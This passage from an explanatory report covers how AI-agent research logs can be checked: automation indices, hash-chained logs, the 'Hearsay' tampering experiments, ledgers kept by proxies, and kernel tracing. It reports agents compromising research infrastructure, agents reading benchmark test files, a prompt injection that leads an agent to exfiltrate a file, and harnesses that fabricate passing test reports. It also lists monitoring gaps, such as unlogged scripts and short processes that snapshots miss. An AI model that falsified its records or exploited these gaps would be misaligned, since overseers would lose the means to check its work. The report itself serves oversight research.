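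There is little evidence yet on how accurate the graphs are. Wu and colleagues have annotated 234 dependencies in ten logs by hand and call the preliminary results promising, but they give no error rates and have not tested the system on very long logs. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that methods which build on recorded or agent-reported links stay close to the evidence but depend on the record being complete. If the harness never recorded the launch of job 48213, the graph would have no node for it. A language model might then connect the configuration directly to the losses, which would make the gap harder to notice.

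### How Anthropic and OpenAI measure their own automation

Outside researchers rarely see frontier developers' records. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from the Georgetown University research center CSET, says that information on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. Chan and colleagues add that the main public data, benchmark scores, may not reflect how much automation happens in practice. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, makes a similar point and turns from public benchmarks to evidence from inside the company. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both published new figures of this kind.

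Anthropic has a prototype measure called the R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company examined internal work records, including Slack messages and other documentation, and rated the work on a scale from the research organization Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic counts as Claude "leading" the work, AI completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

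Slack messages are a sensible source for this purpose because they may contain reasons that an agent's transcript lacks. But since the index relies on them, it is only indirect evidence for the value of harness records. It partly measures how people described the work to each other, so the rating could change if people wrote more about their agents, even if the agents did the same things.

In its post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings, so Claude models were judging how much of the work Claude had led. The result isn't necessarily too high, but the boundary between AL3 and AL4 requires a lot of judgment. Suppose an agent designs and runs a series of experiments, and halfway through a researcher tells it to use a different dataset. One judge might call this supervision and another close direction.

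Neither Mint nor Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports how often people agreed with the models' ratings, what counted as one piece of work, or whether large pieces counted for more than small ones. How the work was counted could matter a great deal. If Claude led nine one-hour tasks and a person led a tenth task that took 27 hours, Claude's share would be 90% of the tasks but 25% of the hours.

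An outsider could apply Epoch's scale to another company, but could not recompute the 26% without the internal messages and the instructions given to the rating models. This may change, since Ghaffary reports that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access comparable to its own employees'. They could rate a sample of the same work, which would be a good test of how much the index depends on the judge.

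Some of Anthropic's other figures come much closer to harness records. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks the agents' actions before they take effect, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or more than 21,000. A second system reads transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of these reach a person, which is one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts and a much smaller share of all transcripts. The figures show that a developer can process records on this scale, but they don't include an estimate of the share of serious cases the monitors miss, which is the error rate that matters most for rare events.

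OpenAI's figures rely more directly on what its coding agents did. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes several measures, which differ in what they count.

| Measure | Result | What OpenAI counted |
|---|---|---|
| Agent time | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in mid-August | Hours that agents ran, in eight-hour days |
| Kind of work | Growth in every category since January | Tokens (short pieces of text) from coding agents, sorted by a list of research activities from Epoch AI |
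| Success | Generally rising from January to July | Researchers' tasks, graded by an "agentic classifier" |
| Human help | At least one intervention in over half of successful tasks of 4–8 hours | Interventions in researchers' tasks |
| Experiments | Record number per active experimenter in August | Experiments, since January 2025 |

Agent time is the easiest to count, but repeating a known failure, as in the Amazon project, would add to the total just as a successful experiment would. The number of experiments has a similar problem, and OpenAI notes that its computing capacity grew a lot over the same period.

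Sorting the tokens by kind of work gives a better idea of what agents are used for. In January, most tokens went into code for research and infrastructure. Since then, technical help and the monitoring of runs have grown considerably, while high-level planning remains a tiny part of the agents' output. Planning takes few tokens whoever does it. A decision to drop a line of research takes one sentence, while the code for a single experiment can take thousands of tokens. The small share of planning therefore doesn't show that agents have little influence on plans.

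The success rate is the most informative of these measures and requires the most judgment. The classifier had to decide whether the agent succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. In presenting the result, the company does not name the model behind the classifier or report how often a person would agree with its grades. It leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes and graph points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

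Leaving out uncertain outcomes makes the grades more reliable, but it probably also removes much of the research that is hardest for agents. A repair to a training script either works or doesn't. On the two NeurIPS questions, the code ran and the papers were complete, and only experts in the field could tell that the agents had not made real progress. An agent could become much better at repairing scripts without improving at questions like these, and OpenAI's success rate would mostly reflect the repairs.

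The figure on human help is also relevant to OpenAI's announcement that it has an automated research intern. The company's definition includes tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but it reports frequent interventions on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This doesn't contradict the announcement, since the definition allows for human direction. It does suggest that people still contribute a good deal to tasks much shorter than those the definition covers.

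One figure in the post is close to what a verifier would want. After agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, OpenAI restricted reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. It reports that between July 20 and August 6, most of the GPU capacity for such experiments on its Astra models went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. A scheduler could supply the GPU hours, but someone also had to classify each run by its purpose. OpenAI does not explain alongside the figure whether this classification came from job names, agent transcripts or the researchers. If a treaty allowed safety experiments and restricted others, the classification would be the step most open to dispute.

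Outsiders can't recheck any of OpenAI's results from the post alone, because they would need the sessions, the classifier and a sample of its grades. One partial check doesn't rely on the agents' records. Researchers have been posting less often in one of the main internal channels for asking other teams for technical help, which fits the growth in technical help from agents. OpenAI also argues that the law should require companies to track their progress publicly, but publishing percentages would not by itself allow anyone to check them.

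### Research that no harness recorded

All of these studies assume that the record is accurate. That was reasonable for the NeurIPS projects, because the people who read the logs had also run the harness. Anthropic and OpenAI do the research, keep the records and choose the grader, and would have a motive to alter a record if a limit depended on it. None of the studies above tested whether a reader would notice an altered record.

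The figures also cover only work that passed through software set up to record it. OpenAI states that its coding-agent metrics cover most but not all use, because its researchers' tools change so quickly. Anthropic's count of 30,000 agents covers one platform. If a researcher writes a short script that calls a model in a loop, starts training runs and saves nothing, a measure based on agent sessions will miss the whole project. Today such an omission would usually be accidental. But if a rule limited the share of research that agents may lead, a developer could lower the reported share by moving some agent-led projects to such scripts, even though agents did as much research as before.

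## Experiments on whether a harness's own record can be checked

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered honest records and made harnesses write false ones, then measured how often cryptography, careful readers and a separately kept account exposed the falsehoods. The title refers to the courtroom rule that a party's own statements about its conduct don't prove that conduct.

A record can be false in several ways. An omission leaves out a real event, a fabrication adds an entry for an event that never happened, and a rewrite changes the entry for a real event. In the invented learning-rate session, the harness could leave out the call that launched the twenty training runs, add an entry for a unit test that the agent never ran, or report the winning loss as 3.350 instead of 3.381.

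### What a hash chain protects

The usual protection for a log is a hash chain. The logging software computes the hash of the first entry and stores it in the second. It then hashes the second entry, including the stored hash, and puts the result in the third. In the notation of Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, every entry $e_i$ satisfies

$$e_i.\mathrm{prev} = H(e_{i-1}),$$

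where $H$ is the hash function. If someone later edits entry 4 of the learning-rate session, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 5. To hide the edit, that person would have to recompute every later hash, which is easy for anyone who controls the whole file. The chain therefore helps only if somebody else already holds one of the later hashes and can compare.

A digital signature shows who produced the entries. The software signs them with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. But a developer that holds the secret key can also sign false entries.

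These techniques are much older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026), which applies them to complete agent sessions, traces hash chaining to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping digital documents. Bindschaedler and colleagues built a recorder that groups an agent's actions into batches and posts a 32-byte code for each batch to a public blockchain, so that even the operator cannot later replace the history undetected. In their tests, it detected every edit, deletion and reordering of past entries without a false alarm and added about 48 microseconds per event.

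Bindschaedler and colleagues also say explicitly that the recorder cannot guarantee that new entries are true once an attacker controls the machine. They aim for integrity, which means that nobody has changed the entries since the software wrote them, but not for completeness, which means that every relevant event has an entry. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove under stated assumptions that integrity alone cannot establish completeness. Bindschaedler and colleagues assume that the attacker breaks in at some point during the run. A verifier has a harder problem, because the party that might want a false entry has controlled the machine from the start.

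Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, an open-source coding assistant, and then made aider falsify that record as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply. In the other 14, it added a closing statement, which the model had not produced, that the agent had re-run the failing test and the whole test suite and that everything had passed. The hash chain still verified on all 28 runs, because it covers whatever the harness writes. When the developer wrote the log, verification is therefore little evidence that the log is accurate.

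### What current frameworks keep

Dai and colleagues also examined the source code of sixteen open agent frameworks, including Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Pi (the harness underneath Hagar's TRACE). None of them keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that produced it. Three (cline, moatless-tools and DeepSeek's harness) keep an append-only log, in which the framework adds entries but leaves earlier ones alone. Each framework writes its own log, so an outsider still has to trust it, and only DeepSeek's harness also computes a checksum over the log. The other thirteen keep no such log.

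A language model did most of this audit, so its reliability is open to question. Claude Sonnet 5 judged each framework three times and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A different model then reviewed the negative verdicts for places the first had missed. A DeepSeek model repeated the audit and also found no framework with a checkable record. It agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and gave partial credit in the remaining case, aider, but a later blind check overruled that credit.

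The human check went less well for the nine other properties the researchers audited. Two people agreed with the model on 26 of 33 verdicts, one short of the 80% agreement the researchers had required in advance, so they make no claims about those properties. That sample contained no verdicts on checkable records. Still, a framework would need visible code to write an outside record, and it seems unlikely that both models overlooked such code in any of the major projects. The audit can't cover software whose source is private, which excludes Claude Code and would exclude any harness that a frontier developer uses only internally.

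One of the audited frameworks loses information without any tampering. SWE-agent, a research harness for fixing software bugs, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends more than one, SWE-agent rejects the reply, sends back a message requesting a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the message. The same happens when a call includes an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept. With GPT-5.5, the records of 19 out of 28 runs were missing tool calls. In total, 37 of 412 calls (9%) were missing, and nothing in the saved files suggested a gap.

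SWE-agent did not carry out the calls it refused, so most of the calls missing from the record were attempts that never ran. The researchers could not explain two of the missing calls. The gap hardly matters for debugging, but it might matter for enforcing a rule about research, since a refused attempt to start a forbidden experiment would be good evidence of what the agent was working toward.

The problem also depended on the model. The researchers counted 4 seriously misleading records from SWE-agent in 28 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 with GPT-5.5. The last figure is below 19 because the automatic comparison, which used preset thresholds, missed four of the records with gaps. A company could therefore start losing entries after switching models, even if nobody had changed the logging code. Most harnesses did much better. Of the 365 unaltered records that the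 researchers compared with an outside account, 33 would have misled a reader, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent.

### What readers notice

A careful reader might still spot that something is wrong with a record that carries no guarantee. To test this, Dai and colleagues had each of five harnesses attempt fourteen programming tasks twice, with a limit of seven minutes per run. Eight tasks re-create failures from real production systems, and six come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software bugs. The researchers ran the whole set with Claude Sonnet 5 and again with DeepSeek V4 Pro, for 140 runs per model, and then ran three of the harnesses with GPT-5.5 for another 84.

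Three models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro) read the records of the first 140 runs, one at a time. With each record, they received the output of the failing test from before the run and the final code changes. The benchmark had produced both, so they did not depend on the harness.

The records clearly helped the models diagnose faults. With them, Claude named the underlying fault in 91% of runs, DeepSeek in 81% and Gemini in 74%. None exceeded 17% when given only the final code. Claude reached 64% with the test output and code changes but no record, so the record added a good deal to those. These percentages are majority verdicts of three grading models. The strictest grader alone would have put the rates with the record at 72% for Claude, 59% for DeepSeek and 49% for Gemini.

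The models were much worse at judging what their answers rested on. Each had to quote the passages it relied on and label their origin, and a mechanical rule then identified who wrote each one. Claude labeled 87% of its quotations as resting on something other than the agent's own words, while the rule put the share at 69%. The corresponding figures were 94% and 48% for DeepSeek, and 96% and 41% for Gemini. Even the rule's figures are on the high side, because they count tool output that only the harness had saved. Some of the quoted passages did not exist, including 15% of DeepSeek's. The rule isn't perfect, but five people who judged a sample of 100 quotations agreed with it on 82. A verifier who screens transcripts with a model may therefore get the right answer about what happened, but should not accept the model's account of how well the evidence supports that answer.

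For the main test, the researchers copied 115 records and altered each copy once, by omitting, rewriting or fabricating something. They didn't want clumsy editing to reveal the changes, so they showed a Claude model both versions side by side and asked which was altered. At first it was right 84% of the time. After five rounds of repairs to the editing script, that fell to 57.5%, which is not significantly better than guessing. A DeepSeek model was still right 61% of the time on the same task, so some traces of the editing probably remained.

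The readers then saw one version at a time, without the other for comparison.

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught 85% of the alterations, but it also called two in five honest records altered. Claude was the most useful reader, though it missed half of the alterations. It caught 66% of fabrications, but only 39% of omissions and 39% of rewrites. The size of the altered passage made little difference.

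Alterations would presumably be rare, so even a 5% rate of false alarms would produce far more false flags than correct ones. Suppose a verifier has 10,000 records and a developer has altered 100 of them. At Claude's rates, the verifier would catch about 49 of the altered records, miss the other 51, and wrongly flag roughly 500 unaltered ones, so fewer than one flag in eleven would be right.

Dai and colleagues also asked Claude and DeepSeek directly whether each aider record, falsified or honest, was a faithful account of the run. Claude rejected all 14 records with the invented test report, perhaps because they contained no output from the supposed test. It rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones, so its verdicts were not useful for finding omissions. The wording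 of the question also mattered. When asked only what had happened in the run, Claude repeated the invented test report as the agent's own statement in all 14 cases.

### How a second writer works

The researchers instead add a second writer outside the harness, which keeps a ledger, its own account of the same run. In the experiments, this writer is a set of small programs that the harness cannot control. This way, checking a record doesn't depend on anyone's sense of whether it looks right.

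Every harness has to send requests to a model and act on a machine, so the programs record at those two points. A logging proxy relays and copies every request to the model and every reply. Operating-system tracing lists the programs started and the files changed on the machine. The ledger has its own hash chain, and a public service time-stamps the latest entry. Another program copies the harness record while the harness is still writing it, so any later edit to the file is easy to see.

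After the run, a script splits the harness record into units. A unit is one passage of the model's text, the content of one tool call, or the output of one tool. The ledger contains tool outputs too, because the harness has to send them to the model. The script then compares the record with the ledger. The harness has omitted any unit that appears only in the ledger, and has invented or rewritten any unit that appears only in the record.

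Suppose that in the learning-rate session the harness deleted from its record the call that launched the twenty training runs. The ledger would still contain the model's reply with that call, so checking the ledger against the record would show that the call was missing. Now suppose the harness showed the model the true loss of 3.381 but saved 3.350. The record would then contain a tool output that the model never received, and checking the record against the ledger would show the mismatch.

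Honest records don't match the ledger perfectly, because a harness may add its own notices, shorten a long file, or stop before it sends the last tool output to the model. Most formats therefore need a few exemptions, which the researchers defined by a unit's place in the record, not its content. The mechanism takes about 230 lines of code, not counting the exemptions and a short rule for each format. The proxy adds roughly a millisecond to each model call. The ledger needs slightly more storage than the records it checks, but the researchers stored it inefficiently, which took almost three times as much.

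### What the comparison found

| Test | False entries or gaps reported | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aider falsifies its own record | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Claude runs, with the original at hand | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
| DeepSeek runs, each record read alone | 109 of 115 | 37 or 1 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs on two more harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

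The tests gradually became more realistic. In the Claude runs, the researchers wrote the rules using the same records they tested them on. The script could also compare each altered copy with its original, which no verifier would have. Of the 17 misses, 15 were in SWE-agent records, where the researchers had run the comparison in only one direction.

In the DeepSeek runs, the script checked each record on its own, using rules that nobody had tuned for these records. It flagged all 28 rewrites, 43 of 44 omissions and 38 of 43 fabrications. The number of false alarms is much less certain. With only the exemptions that the researchers had named in advance, the script flagged 37 of 115 clean records. Most of these contained a final tool output that the harness had never sent to the model, a case the researchers had already exempted for one format. After seeing the results, they extended the exemption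 to two more formats and made a few smaller changes, which left one false alarm. The extension is reasonable, but a low count is expected when rules are tested on the same records they were adjusted to fit.

The GPT-5.5 runs are the best evidence because the researchers committed the rules and exemptions to their code repository before the first run. The script then reported 64 of 66 alterations and reported no false content in the 84 clean records. It reported missing entries in 15 clean SWE-agent records, but those were the real gaps described above. To check that the rules were not too lenient, the researchers also compared 199 clean records from this test and the previous one with the ledger of a different run, and the script flagged every one.

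With no false alarms in 84 records, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. The later tests on cline and opencode add 56 clean records with no false alarms, but their detection figure needs a correction. The script the researchers had registered for opencode could not read opencode's exported database properly and found only 3 of 8 omissions. They counted all 8 after decoding the export; without that step, the total detected would be 47 of 56. The researchers disclose this and the other predictions that failed. Of the 59 predictions registered for the later experiments, 45 held as written.

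The study also includes adversarial tests, in which a model that knew the rules tried to get false entries past them. The model found one gap in the rules. After a small repair, all 50 of its further attempts failed, but the repair also caused two false alarms on 21 clean records from one harness.

Giving the ledger to a model helped much less than the mechanical comparison did. Adding it to the material from the Claude runs changed the models' success rate at naming the fault by at most two percentage points. The researchers did not ask the models to use the ledger to look for alterations, so a model might do this well.

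A harness can also put the same false result in its own record and in what it sends the model. In 14 runs, the researchers set the harness to replace any failing test result with a passing one before it reached either. The proxy then copied the false result into its half of the ledger, which therefore agreed with the harness's record. The other half included exit codes, which programs return when they end to indicate success or failure. These codes contradicted the record in all 11 runs that had a failing result to replace. The check produced no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs.

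An exit code works well for a software test, which either passes or fails, but the result of a training run is usually a number. A run that ends with a loss of 3.402 exits with the same code as one that ends with 3.381, so if a harness reported the wrong loss to both the model and the record, nothing in this ledger would contradict it. To catch this, a verifier would need the training job's own output from another source.

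### Applying this to AI research

All of these results assume that the operator, who runs the sandbox and the ledger, is honest. A dishonest operator could change the ledger and the record together. The model's provider may keep its own copy of each call, which Dai and colleagues offer as a partial check on the operator. They retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls in the main GPT-5.5 test, and each matched the ledger byte for byte. For cline and opencode, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls.

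A startup that builds agents on another company's model could use the provider's account as an independent check. But a frontier developer doing research with its own model is the harness's author, the operator and the provider, so every account would come from the party being verified. A ledger would be worth much more if the verifier ran the proxy or controlled the machine it runs on. If the verifier only received the latest hash at regular intervals, the developer could not rewrite the ledger later, but it could still feed the proxy false data from the start.

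The ledger also has to cover every route to a model. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the sandbox could reach the network only through the proxy, and no attempt to connect elsewhere succeeded. That restriction is practical for a bug fix in a small repository, but a research agent may need the web, a shared forum, a code store and a cluster, any of which could give it access to another model. If an agent used a model through an unlogged route and the harness did not record it either, comparing the ledger with the harness's record would not reveal the missing calls.

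Zhao and colleagues recommend that operators name a second writer for every class of consequential action. The job scheduler is a natural choice for experiment launches. The proxy would record the submission of job 48213, but not the twenty training runs. If someone other than the developer had secured the scheduler's log, a verifier could check it for jobs that no recorded session had launched.

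The tasks in *Hearsay* were also much shorter, lasting at most seven minutes, while the agents in the NeurIPS projects had six days and Amazon's project ran for twelve weeks. Each task involved one agent fixing code, and the study did not test an orchestrator with many agents. Long conversations have to be condensed, but this rarely happened in the study. In two of the DeepSeek runs, aider had the model summarize the conversation but left the summary out of its record. In a project lasting several days, such summaries could determine much of what an agent does.

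False alarms would also accumulate. Suppose the comparison wrongly flags 1% of clean seven-minute runs, a rate the data do not rule out. A six-day record contains more than 1,200 seven-minute periods, so it would almost certainly produce at least one false alarm. A verifier could not treat a single mismatch as proof of tampering and would have to ask the developer to explain each one. Unexplained mismatches might still be rare enough for people to investigate, but the study has no data on this.

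However, a developer that wanted to hide research would probably remove more than one message. If it deleted the record of an entire session whose traffic had passed through the proxy, every unit would be missing, and the gap would be much easier to find than the single alterations in the experiments.

The method would also help determine what an experiment was for, which is the hardest thing to learn from hardware logs. In the learning-rate session, a ledger from a trusted proxy would show that the model wrote its hypothesis before the launch and that the developer had not added a harmless explanation afterwards. It could not show that the hypothesis was the real reason for the experiment.

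## Comparing the record with what the machine did

A harness that accurately saves everything it handles still records only a command and its output, not the programs, files, connections and jobs that may follow from the command. Operating-system tracing can fill in these missing steps if someone can work out which of the machine's events belong to which tool call. The ledger experiments used such tracing to expose false test results.

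### One command in both views

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) recorded an agent's run both in the harness and at the level of the operating system. The agent used the Codex harness and had to find fabricated entries in a bibliography. At one step it ran a few lines of Python that looked up titles in Crossref, a database of scholarly publications. The harness record has a single entry for this step, with the code and its output. The operating system's log shows 35 connections to Crossref for seven titles. Later, the agent ran a script to search Google Scholar, but the script failed because a component was missing. The harness record contains the command and the error message. The system log also shows that the script contacted no outside host.

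In the invented learning-rate session, the two views of the launch would look roughly like this:

| Step | Harness record | Tracing on the agent's machine |
|---|---|---|
| The agent submits the sweep | The command | A shell starts the scheduler's submit program |
| The submit program runs | Nothing | It opens `sweep.sh` and connects to the scheduler |
| The scheduler replies | "Submitted batch job 48213" | Both programs end without an error |
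| Twenty training runs read `sweep.yaml` and start | Nothing | Nothing, because they run on other machines |
| The agent collects the losses | The command and the losses | A program opens the result files |

If the agent had instead run the sweep on its own machine, tracing would have shown the script opening `sweep.yaml` and starting twenty training programs. This would link the settings to the runs, a connection AGENTTRAILS could miss when it works from the harness record alone.

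The order of entries in a harness record can also mislead. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a crash in which a service creates a support ticket, but the agent's software stops before saving the reply. A transcript rebuilt after the restart may omit the call or show it as unanswered. If this happened to the sweep, the agent might submit it again, and forty training runs would take place while the record showed twenty. A trace of the machine would show the submit program running twice.

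Bühler and colleagues also tested whether system-level records reveal much that ordinary tests miss. They ran 77 tasks three times each with three models. In 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed every test. Two people read the system-level reports for these successes and found activity unrelated to the task in 16 of them, including six in which the agent had read the benchmark's test files. The count doesn't show how much of this activity was also visible in the harness record, where a command that prints a test file would be easy to spot.

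### Reading both sides from outside

A system call is a program's request to the kernel, for example to open a file. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of recording these calls. An older Linux facility, ptrace, attaches a tracer to a program and is slow because it switches between program and kernel at each call. Periodic snapshots add less overhead but miss whatever happens between them. A newer facility, eBPF, runs small programs inside the kernel each time a chosen event occurs. The kernel checks these programs before loading them to ensure they can't run forever or corrupt its memory.

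AgentSight, the system that Zheng and colleagues presented in August 2025, uses two sets of eBPF probes. One set, at the encryption library, reads the harness's requests before they are encrypted and the model's replies after they are decrypted, without a proxy or changes to the harness. The other set records programs, files and connections. A filter in the kernel keeps only events from the agent's process and its descendants.

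To join the two streams, AgentSight uses three clues:

- **Process lineage:** the process that acted descends from the agent's process.
- **Timing:** the action came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a model reply.
- **Matching arguments:** a filename, web address or command in the reply also appears in the system call.

Suppose the model's reply contains `python train.py --lr 0.003`, and a tenth of a second later a descendant process of the harness starts with exactly those arguments. The arguments, timing and lineage all link the process to that call. The training script may then open a data file that the reply never mentioned, and only lineage connects that file to the call. If the harness is running five tool calls at once, lineage may show which agent caused an event but not which call.

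A second language model reads the combined trace and judges whether something went wrong. Zheng and colleagues report three cases. In the first, a web page contained hidden instructions that led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server, and AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37 that covered the whole sequence. In the second, the model identified a loop in which a research agent kept repeating the same faulty search call. In the third, six coding agents worked on a shared project, and the trace of 3,153 events showed that some were waiting for each other to release locked files. These cases show that the combined view is useful for diagnosis. Zheng and colleagues write that the three clues "definitively establish" causes, but they don't report how often AgentSight links an event to the wrong model reply.

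### Work that starts later

Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) identify a gap in this method in *AgentLoupe*. An agent can leave a file that a system service picks up hours later. AgentSight neither collects the later events nor links them to the model's reply, because the service's process doesn't descend from the agent's and the delay is far longer than half a second.

An experiment submitted to a scheduler has the same structure. The scheduler starts the training program, possibly long after the agent has ended. Even if the agent and the training program run on the same machine, the training program descends from the scheduler's service, not from the harness.

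AgentLoupe deals with the delay by numbering each new prompt the harness sends and passing that number to any process that acts on the reply, any file the process writes, and any program that later opens the file. In one demonstration, it traced a command in a later session back to an instruction that an earlier session had left in a file.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method but does not read the model traffic. Cui and colleagues compared it with Langfuse, a tool that records what an instrumented application reports. In the test, an agent's script wrote and renamed a file, which an unrelated program then read. Langfuse's trace contained the agent's reported steps but not the later read. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 repetitions with each of its two storage methods, on each of two machines. The workload was designed to produce exactly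 this chain, so the result shows that the mechanism works but not how well it would work on ordinary activity.

Labels can also spread too far. If fifty agents write to one shared results file, every program that reads it could be linked to agents whose results it never used. AgentLoupe starts a new label with each independent prompt to limit this, but Bao and colleagues have not measured how many links are false or missing. Agent-Warden errs toward too many links by design. When a child process ends, Agent-Warden labels the parent too, whether or not the parent used the child's output. Its file labels disappear when the machine restarts, and sometimes when memory runs short.

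### When several processes fit

*ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) puts more emphasis on stating when a link is uncertain. The system keeps reported events, such as an agent's statement that it ran a command, separate from observed events, such as the start of a process. An agent can report a command that never ran, and observing a process doesn't show which agent intended it.

An optional component tries to match the two. For each declared command, it searches for process starts within a short window, three seconds by default, which closes early if the tool reports a result or another command follows. A process counts as a candidate if its program name or its arguments fit the command. If $K(s)$ is the set of candidates for declared command $s$, the rule is

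$$
\phi(s)=
\begin{cases}
r, & \text{if } K(s)=\{r\},\\
\text{no link}, & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

So ExecWeave links the command only if exactly one observed process $r$ fits. Even then, it labels the link as inferred, not causal, and grades it D on a scale where A means a causal link taken directly from system calls. When Wong and Chen replaced this rule with one that always picks the candidate nearest in time, the new rule made false links in the ambiguous cases, where ExecWeave made none.

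The rule fails when the true process is missing from the observations. Suppose two agents under one orchestrator issue `python train.py` almost simultaneously, and the later agent's process crashes before ExecWeave detects it. The earlier agent's process may then be the only candidate, and ExecWeave would credit it to the later agent. Wong and Chen reproduced this error by removing the true process from a constructed event stream and leaving a similar one. In the same set of constructed cases, a much simpler rule based on the program's path did as well as the full method, so they do not claim that their matching is more accurate.

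The ExecWeave paper also describes one real session, in which several agents used the AutoGen framework with a small local model. ExecWeave observed the framework's process and its connection to the model. It resolved all three references from agents to processes, but they all led to the same process because the agents shared it. Tracing processes alone would not show which agent did what in such a framework.

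### Short processes between snapshots

ExecWeave's standard collector, which is meant to work on Windows, macOS and Linux, takes snapshots of the process list, so it can miss a process that starts and ends between two snapshots. The collector also receives notices of changed files, but these don't identify the process that made the change. On Linux, ExecWeave can instead trace system calls, which lets it attribute files and connections to processes.

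The chance of missing a process follows from its length and the interval between snapshots. Suppose a process lasts $L$ seconds, the collector takes a snapshot every $T$ seconds, and the process starts at a random moment in the cycle. The wait until the next snapshot is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to $T$. The snapshot catches the process if this wait is no longer than $L$, so

$$P(\text{caught})=\min\left(1,\frac{L}{T}\right).$$

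A process that lasts 0.1 seconds has a one in five chance of appearing in snapshots taken every half second. One that lasts at least half a second should always appear.

Wong and Chen measured the actual rates by launching short processes at random moments, 30 times for each combination of length and interval. The expected rates below come from applying the formula to the median duration they observed.

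| Median duration | Snapshot interval | Expected | Measured | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 ms | 20 ms | 82% | 18 of 30 (60%) | 42–75% |
| 16 ms | 500 ms | 3% | 0 of 30 (0%) | 0–11% |
| 36 ms | 50 ms | 72% | 17 of 30 (57%) | 39–73% |
| 61 ms | 100 ms | 61% | 21 of 30 (70%) | 52–83% |
| 263 ms | 500 ms | 53% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 27–61% |
| 513 ms | 500 ms | 100% | 30 of 30 (100%) | 89–100% |

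The formula fits fairly well except at the shortest interval, where the collector caught clearly fewer processes than expected. Wong and Chen note that scheduling delays can make the real interval longer than the configured one. Catching 60% of 16-millisecond processes would correspond to a snapshot about every 27 milliseconds instead of every 20. The processes may also have been visible for less time than the measured duration, which runs from when the parent launches the child until the parent is notified that the child has ended.

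Snapshots would easily catch a five-minute training run but would probably miss the command that submitted it. If a submit program runs for 50 milliseconds and the collector takes a snapshot every half second, the chance of catching it is 10%. If an agent submitted twenty jobs one by one, the snapshots would catch only about two of the submissions. A verifier could therefore see many long training processes on a machine without seeing the commands that connect them to an agent.

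### Why the measured costs differ so much

AgentSight slowed its test tasks by an average of 2.9%, while ExecWeave's snapshot collector slowed its tests by 62.3% to 408.8%. The two differ much less in the number of seconds they added.

| Test | Without tracing | With tracing | Added time | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight: understand a repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 4.35 s | 3.4% |
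| AgentSight: write code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 1.10 s | 4.9% |
| AgentSight: compile a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.32 s | 0.4% |
| ExecWeave: short workload | 0.09 s | 0.47 s | 0.38 s | 408.8% |
| ExecWeave: medium workload | 1.29 s | 2.39 s | 1.10 s | 85.2% |
| ExecWeave: long workload | 4.12 s | 6.69 s | 2.57 s | 62.3% |

(ExecWeave's times are medians, and its percentages are the median increase across paired runs.)

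Zheng and colleagues timed whole sessions of Claude Code, which spends part of its time waiting for the model. Wong and Chen timed programs that write, read and hash files and start other processes, without waiting for a model. Their timings also included starting and stopping the collector, which alone can produce a very large percentage increase for a program that needs less than a tenth of a second. If ExecWeave added 2.57 seconds to AgentSight's two-minute repository task, the increase would be about 2%, although it might be larger in practice because the snapshots would continue throughout the session.

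AgentSight's probes run in the kernel only when something happens, and a filter there discards unrelated events. ExecWeave's collector instead checks processes and connections repeatedly, even when nothing has changed.

Even an efficient kernel monitor slows some programs considerably. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) reports that its monitor's simplest policy adds about 240 nanoseconds to a file operation that otherwise takes 1,318, an increase of 18%. A program that spends 5% of its time on such operations would slow down by about 0.9%, and one that does almost nothing else by nearly 18%. An AI developer would therefore probably see a far larger slowdown when preparing a dataset from millions of small files than when running a long calculation on a GPU.

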